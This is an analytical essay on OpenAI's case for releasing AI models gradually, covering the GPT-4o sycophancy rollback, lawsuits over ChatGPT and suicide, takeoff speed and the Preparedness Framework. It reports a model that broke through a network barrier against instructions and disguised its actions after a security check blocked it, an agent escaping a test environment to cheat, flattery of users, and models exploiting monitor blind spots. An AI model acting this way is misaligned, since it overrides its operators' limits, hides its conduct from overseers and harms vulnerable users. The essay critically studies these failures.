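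Part of his confidence came from being able to undo mistakes. When the interviewer asked how he could guarantee that ChatGPT wouldn't harm the 2024 election, he said that OpenAI didn't know what would happen, but "we can take it back". OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo everything the model has already done, such as spreading a false story to people who have since read it.

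The interview also included an example of the loop working. GPT-4 was much less likely than OpenAI's earlier systems to help someone who asked how to make a bomb. But OpenAI could have predicted such requests without a public release, and it had spent about seven months testing GPT-4 before launch. To support the argument for release, an example would have to involve a failure that this kind of testing would miss.

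Altman expected that learning from releases would take more work as models improved. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he told a student that OpenAI would have to watch more closely how people used each release and take smaller steps, which he also discussed with Fridman.

Altman repeated the phrase about stakes on 11 April 2025, in an interview with TED's head, Chris Anderson, at the TED conference. According to The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power* (2025), Anderson asked why people had left OpenAI's safety team, and Altman pointed to the company's track record with about a tenth of the world using its systems. Anderson replied that the track record wasn't really the issue, because people feared that they might "wake up one day and the world is ending". Altman agreed that the stakes would rise as models improved, but he still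 thought that people learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

Anderson's objection seems right, since OpenAI had never released an AI that could outwit its makers. Altman's condition will also stop holding at some point, because the stakes won't stay low, and he didn't say how anyone would recognise that point.

It is also unclear whose stakes Altman meant. He told Anderson that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If something goes badly wrong for one user in a million each week, the risk to any one person is tiny, but 500 people are harmed each week.

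### The update that flattered its users

Two weeks after the TED interview, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and accidentally made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of the mistake.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which probably rewarded flattery because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

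The company's automated tests generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert staff who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

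Users noticed quickly. One complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. They started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

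Afterwards OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce small updates. It had not proactively announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. That fits badly with the idea that releases teach the public, because people can hardly learn from a change they haven't been told about.

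This episode supports OpenAI's argument fairly well. The company found a fault that its tests had missed, withdrew the update within days and changed its procedures. It also discovered, as no laboratory could have by itself, how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

But OpenAI's own testers had already warned it about the new version, and it overruled them because users liked that version. User approval had helped to cause the model's flattery and then helped to hide it. OpenAI learned of the problem only because the flattery became so absurd that people complained. Users might have only praised a model that flattered them more skilfully, so their feedback is probably a poor way to find harms they enjoy.

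### Learning from staff instead of the public

The second detailed example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. OpenAI had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. A limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring.

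The model's persistence caused problems that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one evaluation, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly and was told to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions told participants to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the internet, then published its results on GitHub. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and disguised what it was doing after a security check blocked it.

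OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that models which did better on them also behaved better in actual use.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because models were forgetting them.
3. It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task, and can stop it and alert the user. Each step in a harmful sequence may look acceptable alone.
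4. It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The claim about evaluations is well supported. The experience shows the value of iterative deployment only if "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff. In 2023 Altman wanted society and AI to adapt to each other, but here the public had no access to the model, and only the company learned from its use.

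The public received a written account of a danger in a system it couldn't try. This was close to an abstract warning, except that the events had already happened. The account may well have taught readers more about losing control of AI than years of using ChatGPT would have. The July report therefore supports the claim that the company learns from gradual release, but weakens the claim that the public needs access in order to learn.

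The staff trial also suggests a safer way to learn from a model's use, because staff agreed to take part, knew that the model was experimental, and were monitored. Ordinary users of a new release often have none of these protections. The difference matters less for faults that appear only among millions of users, such as the flattery.

However, internal use doesn't keep every mistake inside the company, and the Hugging Face hack of the same month also began in testing. In the benchmark case, OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but several participants had already seen it and used its method. While another company was testing Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, the model also found the method, built on it and credited OpenAI's submission. The leaked information was a harmless and rather useful training technique, but if it had been dangerous, closing the page would not have undone the leak.

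The success of the new safeguards also calls for some caution, because OpenAI designed the tests around failures it had already seen, replayed only a few situations, and decided for itself which remaining failures were minor. One action it labeled "low-severity" would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop if the command hadn't timed out.

### Adam Raine and the question of whose stakes

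Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, the day of Altman's TED interview. His father, Matthew Raine, noted the shared date when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In his written testimony (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*), he asked "low stakes for who?" after quoting Altman's remark about getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low.

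According to Raine, Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework and over several months came to treat it as his closest companion. Raine alleges that the chatbot validated his son's darkest thoughts, encouraged him to hide them from his family and guided him towards suicide. The family thought it was a study tool and didn't know it could be dangerous. Raine wrote that they found the conversations "by chance" about a week after Adam's death, when they got into his phone expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media.

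This matters for OpenAI's argument because the company can fix only the failures it knows about. The people best placed to report this one were Adam, who had died, and his parents, who didn't know where to look. Raine says that OpenAI's systems flagged messages like Adam's internally but that the company told neither parents nor the authorities. In his later answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) argued that OpenAI should not be able to keep such tragedies secret. If he is right about the flags, OpenAI had some of the information it needed to learn from these cases, while the rest of society had none of it.

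Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn people about it, and that the company was negligent.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing that November, it called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in December that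 the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Raine counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, six times as many as in his son's. Both his figure and OpenAI's could be correct, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a harmful conversation, as Raine says ChatGPT did. A court will have to decide what effect those conversations had.

The company also argued that any harm was partly due to Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

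Whatever its legal merits, the defence is awkward for OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. Altman justifies releasing systems early by saying that people will use them in ways nobody foresaw. A company that relies on unforeseen uses to learn can't easily blame users when those uses go wrong. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide before launching them, so it had foreseen the subject, even if it hadn't foreseen conversations that went on for months.

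The Raine case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Many of the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In July, lawyers told the court that there could be 50 or more suits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years.

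By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits, and the two sides disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The answer affects who pays for early mistakes. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can be liable for defects even if it was careful, so it would bear much of the cost. If ChatGPT is a service, as the company argues, injured people would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and would bear the cost of mistakes it made despite taking care.

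Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. The states also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, so the company may have to answer in court for mistakes in its internal tests as well as in its released products.

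After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that can notify parents about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which suggests that the old tests hadn't covered such conversations well. The long-running model exposed a similar gap a few months later, because OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks. In both cases the danger built up over time, but the tests mostly covered single answers or short pieces of work.

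It is too early to say whether those changes worked. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and failed to end the conversation when his son became suicidal. One case that no court has yet judged can't show whether such failures have become rarer. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and his father said the family was "not worried". Like the Raines, they had seen the technology in ordinary use and found it reassuring.

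### Which failures the loop can catch

The flattering update was an easy mistake to learn from because huge numbers of people used it, many of them noticed the flattery, and OpenAI could withdraw the model. Any of these advantages may be missing when the harm is more serious.

Small pre-launch trials can miss rare failures. If a failure affects a fraction p of users, the chance that a trial of n people contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests involve a small number of users, so the table assumes a trial of 10,000 people followed by a release to 500 million.

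| Share of users affected | Chance of at least one case in the trial | Expected cases after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1% | 500 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 0.01% | 5 |

OpenAI is right that a wide release reveals rarer failures that a trial can't, but it does so only by letting them happen to people.

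The company also finds its mistakes only if somebody notices and reports them. Suppose it hears about one case in fifty. On average, fifty people will have come to harm by the time it hears about the first. Even then it may not recognise the problem, because some harms would have happened anyway. Raine's testimony cites an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. With the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed in August 2025, that is about two in every million. Most of these people might have died without ChatGPT, so complaints would not show whether it was making things worse. To find out, the company would have to compare death rates or read the conversations.

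OpenAI can correct a model after a mistake, but it can't always undo the harm. If a user dies, the company can still improve the model, and later users may be safer, but the person who died gains nothing. The people harmed probably didn't know they were part of an experiment. Many useful technologies have developed in this way, and a society may reasonably accept it for small risks, particularly if it compensates those who are harmed. It is harder to accept when the users are children or when the company could have found the fault by testing for longer.

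If a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently removes human control, the company can't apply what it learned to a later release. OpenAI seems to accept part of this point, since its March 2025 statement on safety lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible results of AI failures. OpenAI also warns that what developers learn from earlier models is useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

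OpenAI's best answer is that rare disasters often have common, milder precursors. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied near misses as well as crashes. The July 2026 report describes a model that got past a barrier to publish some code, which can be seen as a small, survivable version of a model escaping its makers' control. Studying such precursors is probably the most convincing use of iterative deployment against catastrophic risk, and it doesn't require a public release.

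Learning from releases works only if the early signs of serious failures stay visible. When OpenAI's long-running model evaded the security check, it described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, which made the behaviour much easier to understand. OpenAI also warned that a model able to work over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. A more capable model might exploit them without mentioning it, and OpenAI could then mistake the drop in visible failures for progress.

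The March 2025 statement proposes keeping models whose risks outweigh their benefits in secure settings, restricting them to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies they develop. OpenAI could still learn a good deal from such a model, but most people would never use it and would have to rely on the company's description of what it can do.

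## Whether AI progress is gradual enough for the argument to hold

Studying early, mild failures helps only if the next system resembles the last one and arrives after people have had time to act on what they learned. OpenAI has assumed both since it stopped expecting AGI to come in a sudden jump. In March 2025, it called the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". That October, in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said AGI will "go whooshing by" and will be "more continuous than we thought".

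Altman's example was the Turing test, popularly understood as whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. People had long treated it as the most important test of AI, and passing it had seemed impossibly far away. When AI passed it, "the world freaked out for like a week, two weeks", and then life went on. He concluded that people and societies adapt much more easily than anyone thinks.

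OpenAI's argument also depends on the next system being as easy to control as the last, and people getting used to one system is weak evidence of that. Altman also told his hosts that he still expected "some really strange or scary moments", and that the lack of a giant disaster so far didn't mean there would never be one.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

AI forecasters usually call progress continuous when each new result falls roughly where the past trend would have put it. Progress can therefore be continuous and still very fast. For example, bacteria that double every twenty minutes grow smoothly but can spoil a meal overnight.

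The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* in a series where writers speak only for themselves. The writer suspects that OpenAI's March 2025 statement uses "continuous" to mean slow and gradual. But OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The writer calls this "doublespeak", because centuries of change packed into a few years wouldn't be manageable just because they were predictable. That reading goes slightly beyond OpenAI's words, since the company expected the transformation to start within a few years and didn't say when it would finish. Still, OpenAI has never explained how fast a continuous process could go before its argument stopped working.

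Altman himself has come to expect a faster takeoff:

- In early 2025 he told users of Reddit, a discussion site, that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.
- In February 2026 he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reported. He was speaking in New Delhi alongside a summit on AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).
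- In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses people, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He expected it to be hugely positive.

That August, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, said in a conversation recorded for a16z that he still thought the biggest changes might arrive gradually (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026).

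These remarks can all be true if progress is both smooth and fast. But in 2023 Altman valued a slow takeoff because it would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and society more time to adapt. A smooth takeoff gives them that time only if it is also slow. His February 2026 remark therefore weakens his case, even if he was right about continuity in October 2025.

### Why OpenAI wanted AGI early

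In his 2023 essay, Altman describes four possible futures, depending on whether AGI arrives soon or later and whether it then leads quickly or slowly to something much stronger.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives soon | The safest case, according to "many of us" at OpenAI | Little time to prepare, before or after |
| AGI arrives late | Time before and after, but less likely in Altman's view | Long preparation, then a sudden change |

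Altman gave two reasons for preferring that AGI arrive soon, even though a later date would leave more years for safety research. He thought shorter timelines made it easier for developers to coordinate. He didn't explain why, but it may be because, according to a footnote, he expected AGI to need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it. He also thought shorter timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less "compute overhang".

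Compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody is yet using for the most capable AI they could build. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy of a human-level AI needs 100 chips. If researchers invent it when the world has a million suitable chips, they can run 10,000 copies. If they invent it ten years later, when there are 100 million chips, they can run a million copies on the first day. With the earlier invention, the number of copies could grow to a million only as factories made more chips, so people would have those ten years to adjust.

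On this view, companies should always build the strongest AI their chips allow, so that no large reserve of unused computing power builds up. This supports building AI without delay but gives no separate reason to release it, since a company could use up the reserve just as well by training one giant model after another in secret.

Altman's plans to expand the supply of chips also seem to conflict with the argument. In February 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own 2023 reasoning, more computing power makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. If OpenAI has to hurry because spare chips are dangerous, it shouldn't try to make far more of them.

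Altman could reply that the new chips won't be spare. At a data centre site in Texas in September 2025, he said that everything OpenAI was building "won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). That removes the simplest kind of overhang, where chips sit idle, but a company can move busy chips to other work. Altman told a16z that when OpenAI runs short of chips, it almost always puts research ahead of its products, although a very popular new feature sometimes takes chips from research for a while. If OpenAI built an AI that could do excellent research, it could presumably take chips away from ordinary chatbots and run many copies of the new system quite soon. Chips designed for today's models might run a very different kind of AI badly, which would limit how many copies OpenAI could run.

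Software can create an overhang too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better software makes hardware more productive. A big enough software improvement would have much the same effect as a sudden delivery of chips, and building the strongest possible model every year doesn't prevent that. So Altman's argument about overhang is reasonable for hardware but doesn't rule out a sudden jump from better software.

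### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones

Altman shared a draft of the 2023 essay with Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time. Soares later published his comments on the draft, with blunter versions of some. He welcomed Altman's promise of caution and call for public scrutiny, but rejected the essay's central idea.

Soares didn't think deploying weaker systems would help with the situations he had in mind, where developers get only one chance. He expected sharp changes that had almost nothing to do with how gradually a company released its products. He also expected the first AGIs to be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so he compared giving everyone early access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He was happy for the benefits to be shared widely, and for access to be shared too once the most dangerous period was over.

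Soares also questioned whether researchers need ever stronger models to make progress on safety. He thought that if capabilities stopped improving, there would still be many years of useful work to do on existing systems, especially in finding out how they work inside. He suspected that continuous release was partly a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable research. By his account, Altman rephrased some sentences to make them compatible with more points of view, but didn't really engage with the arguments.

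The comments state the disagreement more than they argue for it, as Soares acknowledged about the sharp changes he predicted. They won't give much reason to change their mind to a reader who doubts that AI will advance suddenly. Many people who work on AI safety doubt it too. They point out that a program able to improve its own code would still need chips, experimental data and physical equipment, which all take time to obtain.

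However, lessons from weak systems could fail to carry over even if progress is gradual. The MIRI writer points to OpenAI's 2023 admission that its techniques for aligning AI would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on human supervision. Training that rewards the answers people prefer stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones, because it then rewards whatever looks good to them.

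A model's ability may grow smoothly and still reach a point where people can no longer check its work, much as a bridge loaded one kilogram at a time can collapse. What OpenAI learned from supervising earlier systems might not apply after that point.

OpenAI hopes that AI will help solve this problem. Its March 2025 statement mentioned research in which AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws, and said that increased intelligence could help align superintelligence, though this was "not yet proven". The MIRI writer replies that the critique research came out in June 2022, about a year before OpenAI admitted that its methods wouldn't scale. The writer also considers the overall plan dangerous, because an AI able to solve alignment might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where those two thresholds are or how far apart. If the threshold for catastrophe comes first,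 OpenAI will reach it while trying to build an AI that can solve alignment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long analysis of the same statement. He thought it was a strong document given its assumptions, and he supported releasing models gradually for now, with suitable precautions. He distinguished models that a company runs itself, and can switch off, from models that it publishes for anyone to download. But he challenged three of OpenAI's assumptions:

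- AI will remain a tool that acts on people's instructions. Mowshowitz expects competition to push people to hand over more and more decisions, even if the AI is well aligned.
- The economy will stay recognisable, so that savings, property and basic rights keep their value.
- No abrupt change will make safety methods obsolete. Mowshowitz thinks such methods may stop working at about the time when failures become much more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both.

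A smooth increase in ability can also have an abrupt effect once a process no longer needs any people. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour or an AI a minute. Automating the first step cuts the job from 600 minutes to 541, which few people would notice. After nine steps are automated it takes 69 minutes, and automating the last one cuts it to 10. The final improvement in the AI is no bigger than the others, but it makes the job about seven times faster and removes the last person who might have noticed a mistake.

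Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment is a good strategy only if it helps a company see when to stop. OpenAI's plan to keep the riskiest models in secure settings answers part of his objection, if tests reveal in time that a model has become that risky.

The Hugging Face attack gives OpenAI's argument some support because it was recoverable. An agent powered by two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to cheat on an evaluation, but Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. One such incident doesn't show that later failures will also start out recoverable.

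MIRI's alternative also has a gap. The writer says scientists can make predictions without running every dangerous experiment, and cites the many large animals that died out around the time humans reached their regions. This is decent evidence that intelligence confers power, but it doesn't show how to control a machine, and researchers will probably need capable models to learn that.

### A calculation of lead time

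Even if the lessons carry over, society needs enough time to use them. The time it has, called the lead time, runs from the first public sign of an ability to the arrival of a dangerous form of it. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't measure any real system.

Let *n* be the number of times an ability has to double between the first public sign and the danger point, and let *d* be the number of months each doubling takes. Then

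lead time = *n* × *d*.

If danger is three doublings away, society has a year when each doubling takes four months and six months when each takes two. The table compares these periods with a law that takes eighteen months from the first sign of danger to come into force.

| Months per doubling | Lead time | When the law takes effect | Ability by then, relative to the danger point |
|---|---|---|---|
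| 6 | 18 months | Just in time | Equal |
| 4 | 12 months | 6 months late | About 2.8 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months late | 64 times |

Eighteen months would be fast. California's SB 53 came 34 months after ChatGPT.

If an ability doubles every two months, people would have to act on the first sign of it, nine doublings before the danger point, to give the law enough time. The ability would then be about 500 times weaker, and legislators would be regulating something that looked harmless. Waiting for clearer evidence is normally sensible, but here each doubling they wait uses up two months of the time they need.

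The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If AI speeds up the research behind each new model, doublings may get shorter. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first three then take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months, and all the later ones together take at most one more month. In practice, something such as the supply of chips would stop this. But the example shows how a smooth process could give an onlooker seven months of visible change and then feel like a jump.

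Real dangers are harder to measure. Being able to carry out half of a cyberattack may be almost harmless, and nobody knows how many doublings separate a worrying model from a catastrophic one. Companies can reduce that uncertainty by testing for early forms of dangerous abilities. Gradual release can also help by showing the public the first signs sooner, but it doesn't slow the doublings.

### What 2026 suggests about the pace

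OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, nine weeks after releasing GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra followed ten weeks later and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after that. At this rate, an eighteen-month legislative process would span about eight releases. The gaps alone don't show that progress is speeding up, because a company could release more often by making each step smaller, as Altman considered in his conversation with Lex Fridman.

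Altman's own account is more worrying. In New Delhi he suggested that the technology OpenAI used internally was speeding up its research so much that AGI was "pretty close". The company had recently said that its coding model Codex 5.3 helped create itself, according to The Decoder. In the October 2025 interview, he already hoped that language models would become good enough to find the next breakthrough and perhaps do better research than everyone at OpenAI put together. If that happens, each model shortens the wait for the next one, as in the second version of the calculation.

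He may also have underestimated the pace. In October 2025 he had seen only small examples of AI doing new science, and he expected important discoveries within two years. By July 2026, about nine months later, an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Discoveries that come earlier than expected are a problem for a strategy that depends on people knowing roughly what is coming.

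Outsiders need better information to judge whether AI progress is gradual enough. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls public disclosure about the science of AI development "minimal". It proposes that companies report how well AI can do particular research tasks, how far they have automated their own research, and any incidents. Legislators could then roughly estimate how long they have, instead of relying on an executive's sense of the pace.

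Companies also have stronger models than the public has seen. Altman told a16z that OpenAI would not invest so heavily if it had only its current model, but that "We get to see a year or two in advance". He may have meant forecasts from its research plans as well as working systems. But in February 2026 he hinted that OpenAI had models beyond those it had released. Its staff also used the long-running model that caused trouble that summer while the public had no access to it.

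The effect of a gap between having a model and releasing it depends on where the danger comes from. If an AI could do great damage inside a company's own computers, the danger may arrive before the public sees the first sign of it. A three-month gap would cut a twelve-month lead time to nine months, and a six-month lead time to three. If the danger comes from criminals using the model, holding it back delays the danger too and gives defenders time to prepare.

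That second benefit depends largely on the company telling people what its models can do. American officials could respond so quickly to Mythos because Anthropic had announced the model's abilities. Altman's remark that "the world is not prepared" gave only a vague warning, because he didn't say what his unreleased models could do.

People can remain unaware of what released models can do. In October 2025, Altman described a "capability overhang" in which most people still thought only of ChatGPT, some programmers who used OpenAI's coding tool Codex thought those people had no idea what was going on, and a few scientists thought the same of the programmers. The public may therefore first see signs of an ability well after its release, when somebody outside a small group of experts notices it.

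### Whether releases speed up rivals

Releasing a model can also shorten the lead time by making competitors hurry. In his 2023 essay, Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment.

That October, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, published a paper called *Decoding Intentions* with colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. It was mainly about costly signals, which are statements or actions that harm the sender if it doesn't follow through. Governments and companies can use them to show that they mean what they say about AI. One of the paper's three case studies was about companies that develop language models.

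OpenAI had tried to demonstrate its commitment to safety by publishing a detailed document about GPT-4's risks. Toner and her co-authors thought ChatGPT had overshadowed this effort. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview, and customers were already widely using the model behind it. But the launch created a sense of urgency at rival companies, and some tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to release products faster.

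By contrast, Anthropic gave up possible revenue by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper praised it for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", a line quoted in *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a New York Times article.

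The word "appeared" is fair, because there were other causes. Google already had strong models and would probably have released some of them eventually. Anthropic's restraint may not have prevented much racing either, since rivals can hear about a model that a company hasn't released. Still, the Google example is a plausible case of a release making another company less careful. It also complicates the idea of small steps, because the model underlying ChatGPT was not new. Competitors reacted to ChatGPT's popularity, which OpenAI had not expected.

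Altman called Toner to complain that the paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's handling of data, and Altman thought criticism from inside the board was damaging. He told colleagues in an email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", according to Futurism. Toner said the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board.

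His reported objection was about the harm to OpenAI, not whether ChatGPT had made rivals cut corners. A chief executive may reasonably expect directors to raise criticisms privately, but that doesn't answer the paper's argument.

Altman gave a more relevant answer on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that, when asked about slowing down, he described an intense race whose winners' values would shape the future and said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would. If rivals would go just as fast anyway, a company that waits loses influence without giving society more time. But the Google example suggests that rivals' speed depends partly on what OpenAI does. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a company that releases each model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same.

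Releases can also help rivals directly by making it much easier to distill a model, which means training another model on its outputs. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warned that Chinese developers were using distillation to stay closer behind American companies. It feared that more capable Chinese models would copy the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 and help groups that break into American infrastructure. Each release may therefore shorten the time before less careful developers have something similar.

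Altman could reasonably answer that the same publicity prompts governments to act. He told a16z that people dismissed talk of AGI before ChatGPT, and then "all of a sudden they really cared". In the earlier illustration, a launch that cut the doubling time from four months to three would shorten the lead time by three months, so it would be worthwhile only if it brought the law forward by more than that. ChatGPT may have sped up California's legislation that much, but it didn't do so in Congress.

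## When OpenAI's leaders say release or training should stop

In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. The downsides he listed were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race between developers. He didn't explain how to measure the balance or who would decide that it had shifted. The commitment covered only deployment, so OpenAI could have kept it by withholding a model from the public while training a stronger one.

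### The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI gave itself more definite rules in December 2023 and published a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. It was still using that version's thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rules concern "severe harm", by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

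OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause harm on that scale. To qualify, an ability must make possible something that older tools don't, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. The last criterion covers cases in which a company can't release a model, watch what happens and then fix any problems. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past deployments teach it a lot about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

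Each ability has two thresholds:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat by itself using laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
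| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level is dangerous even inside the company, so OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This second promise goes well beyond the 2023 essay because it can stop training as well as release.

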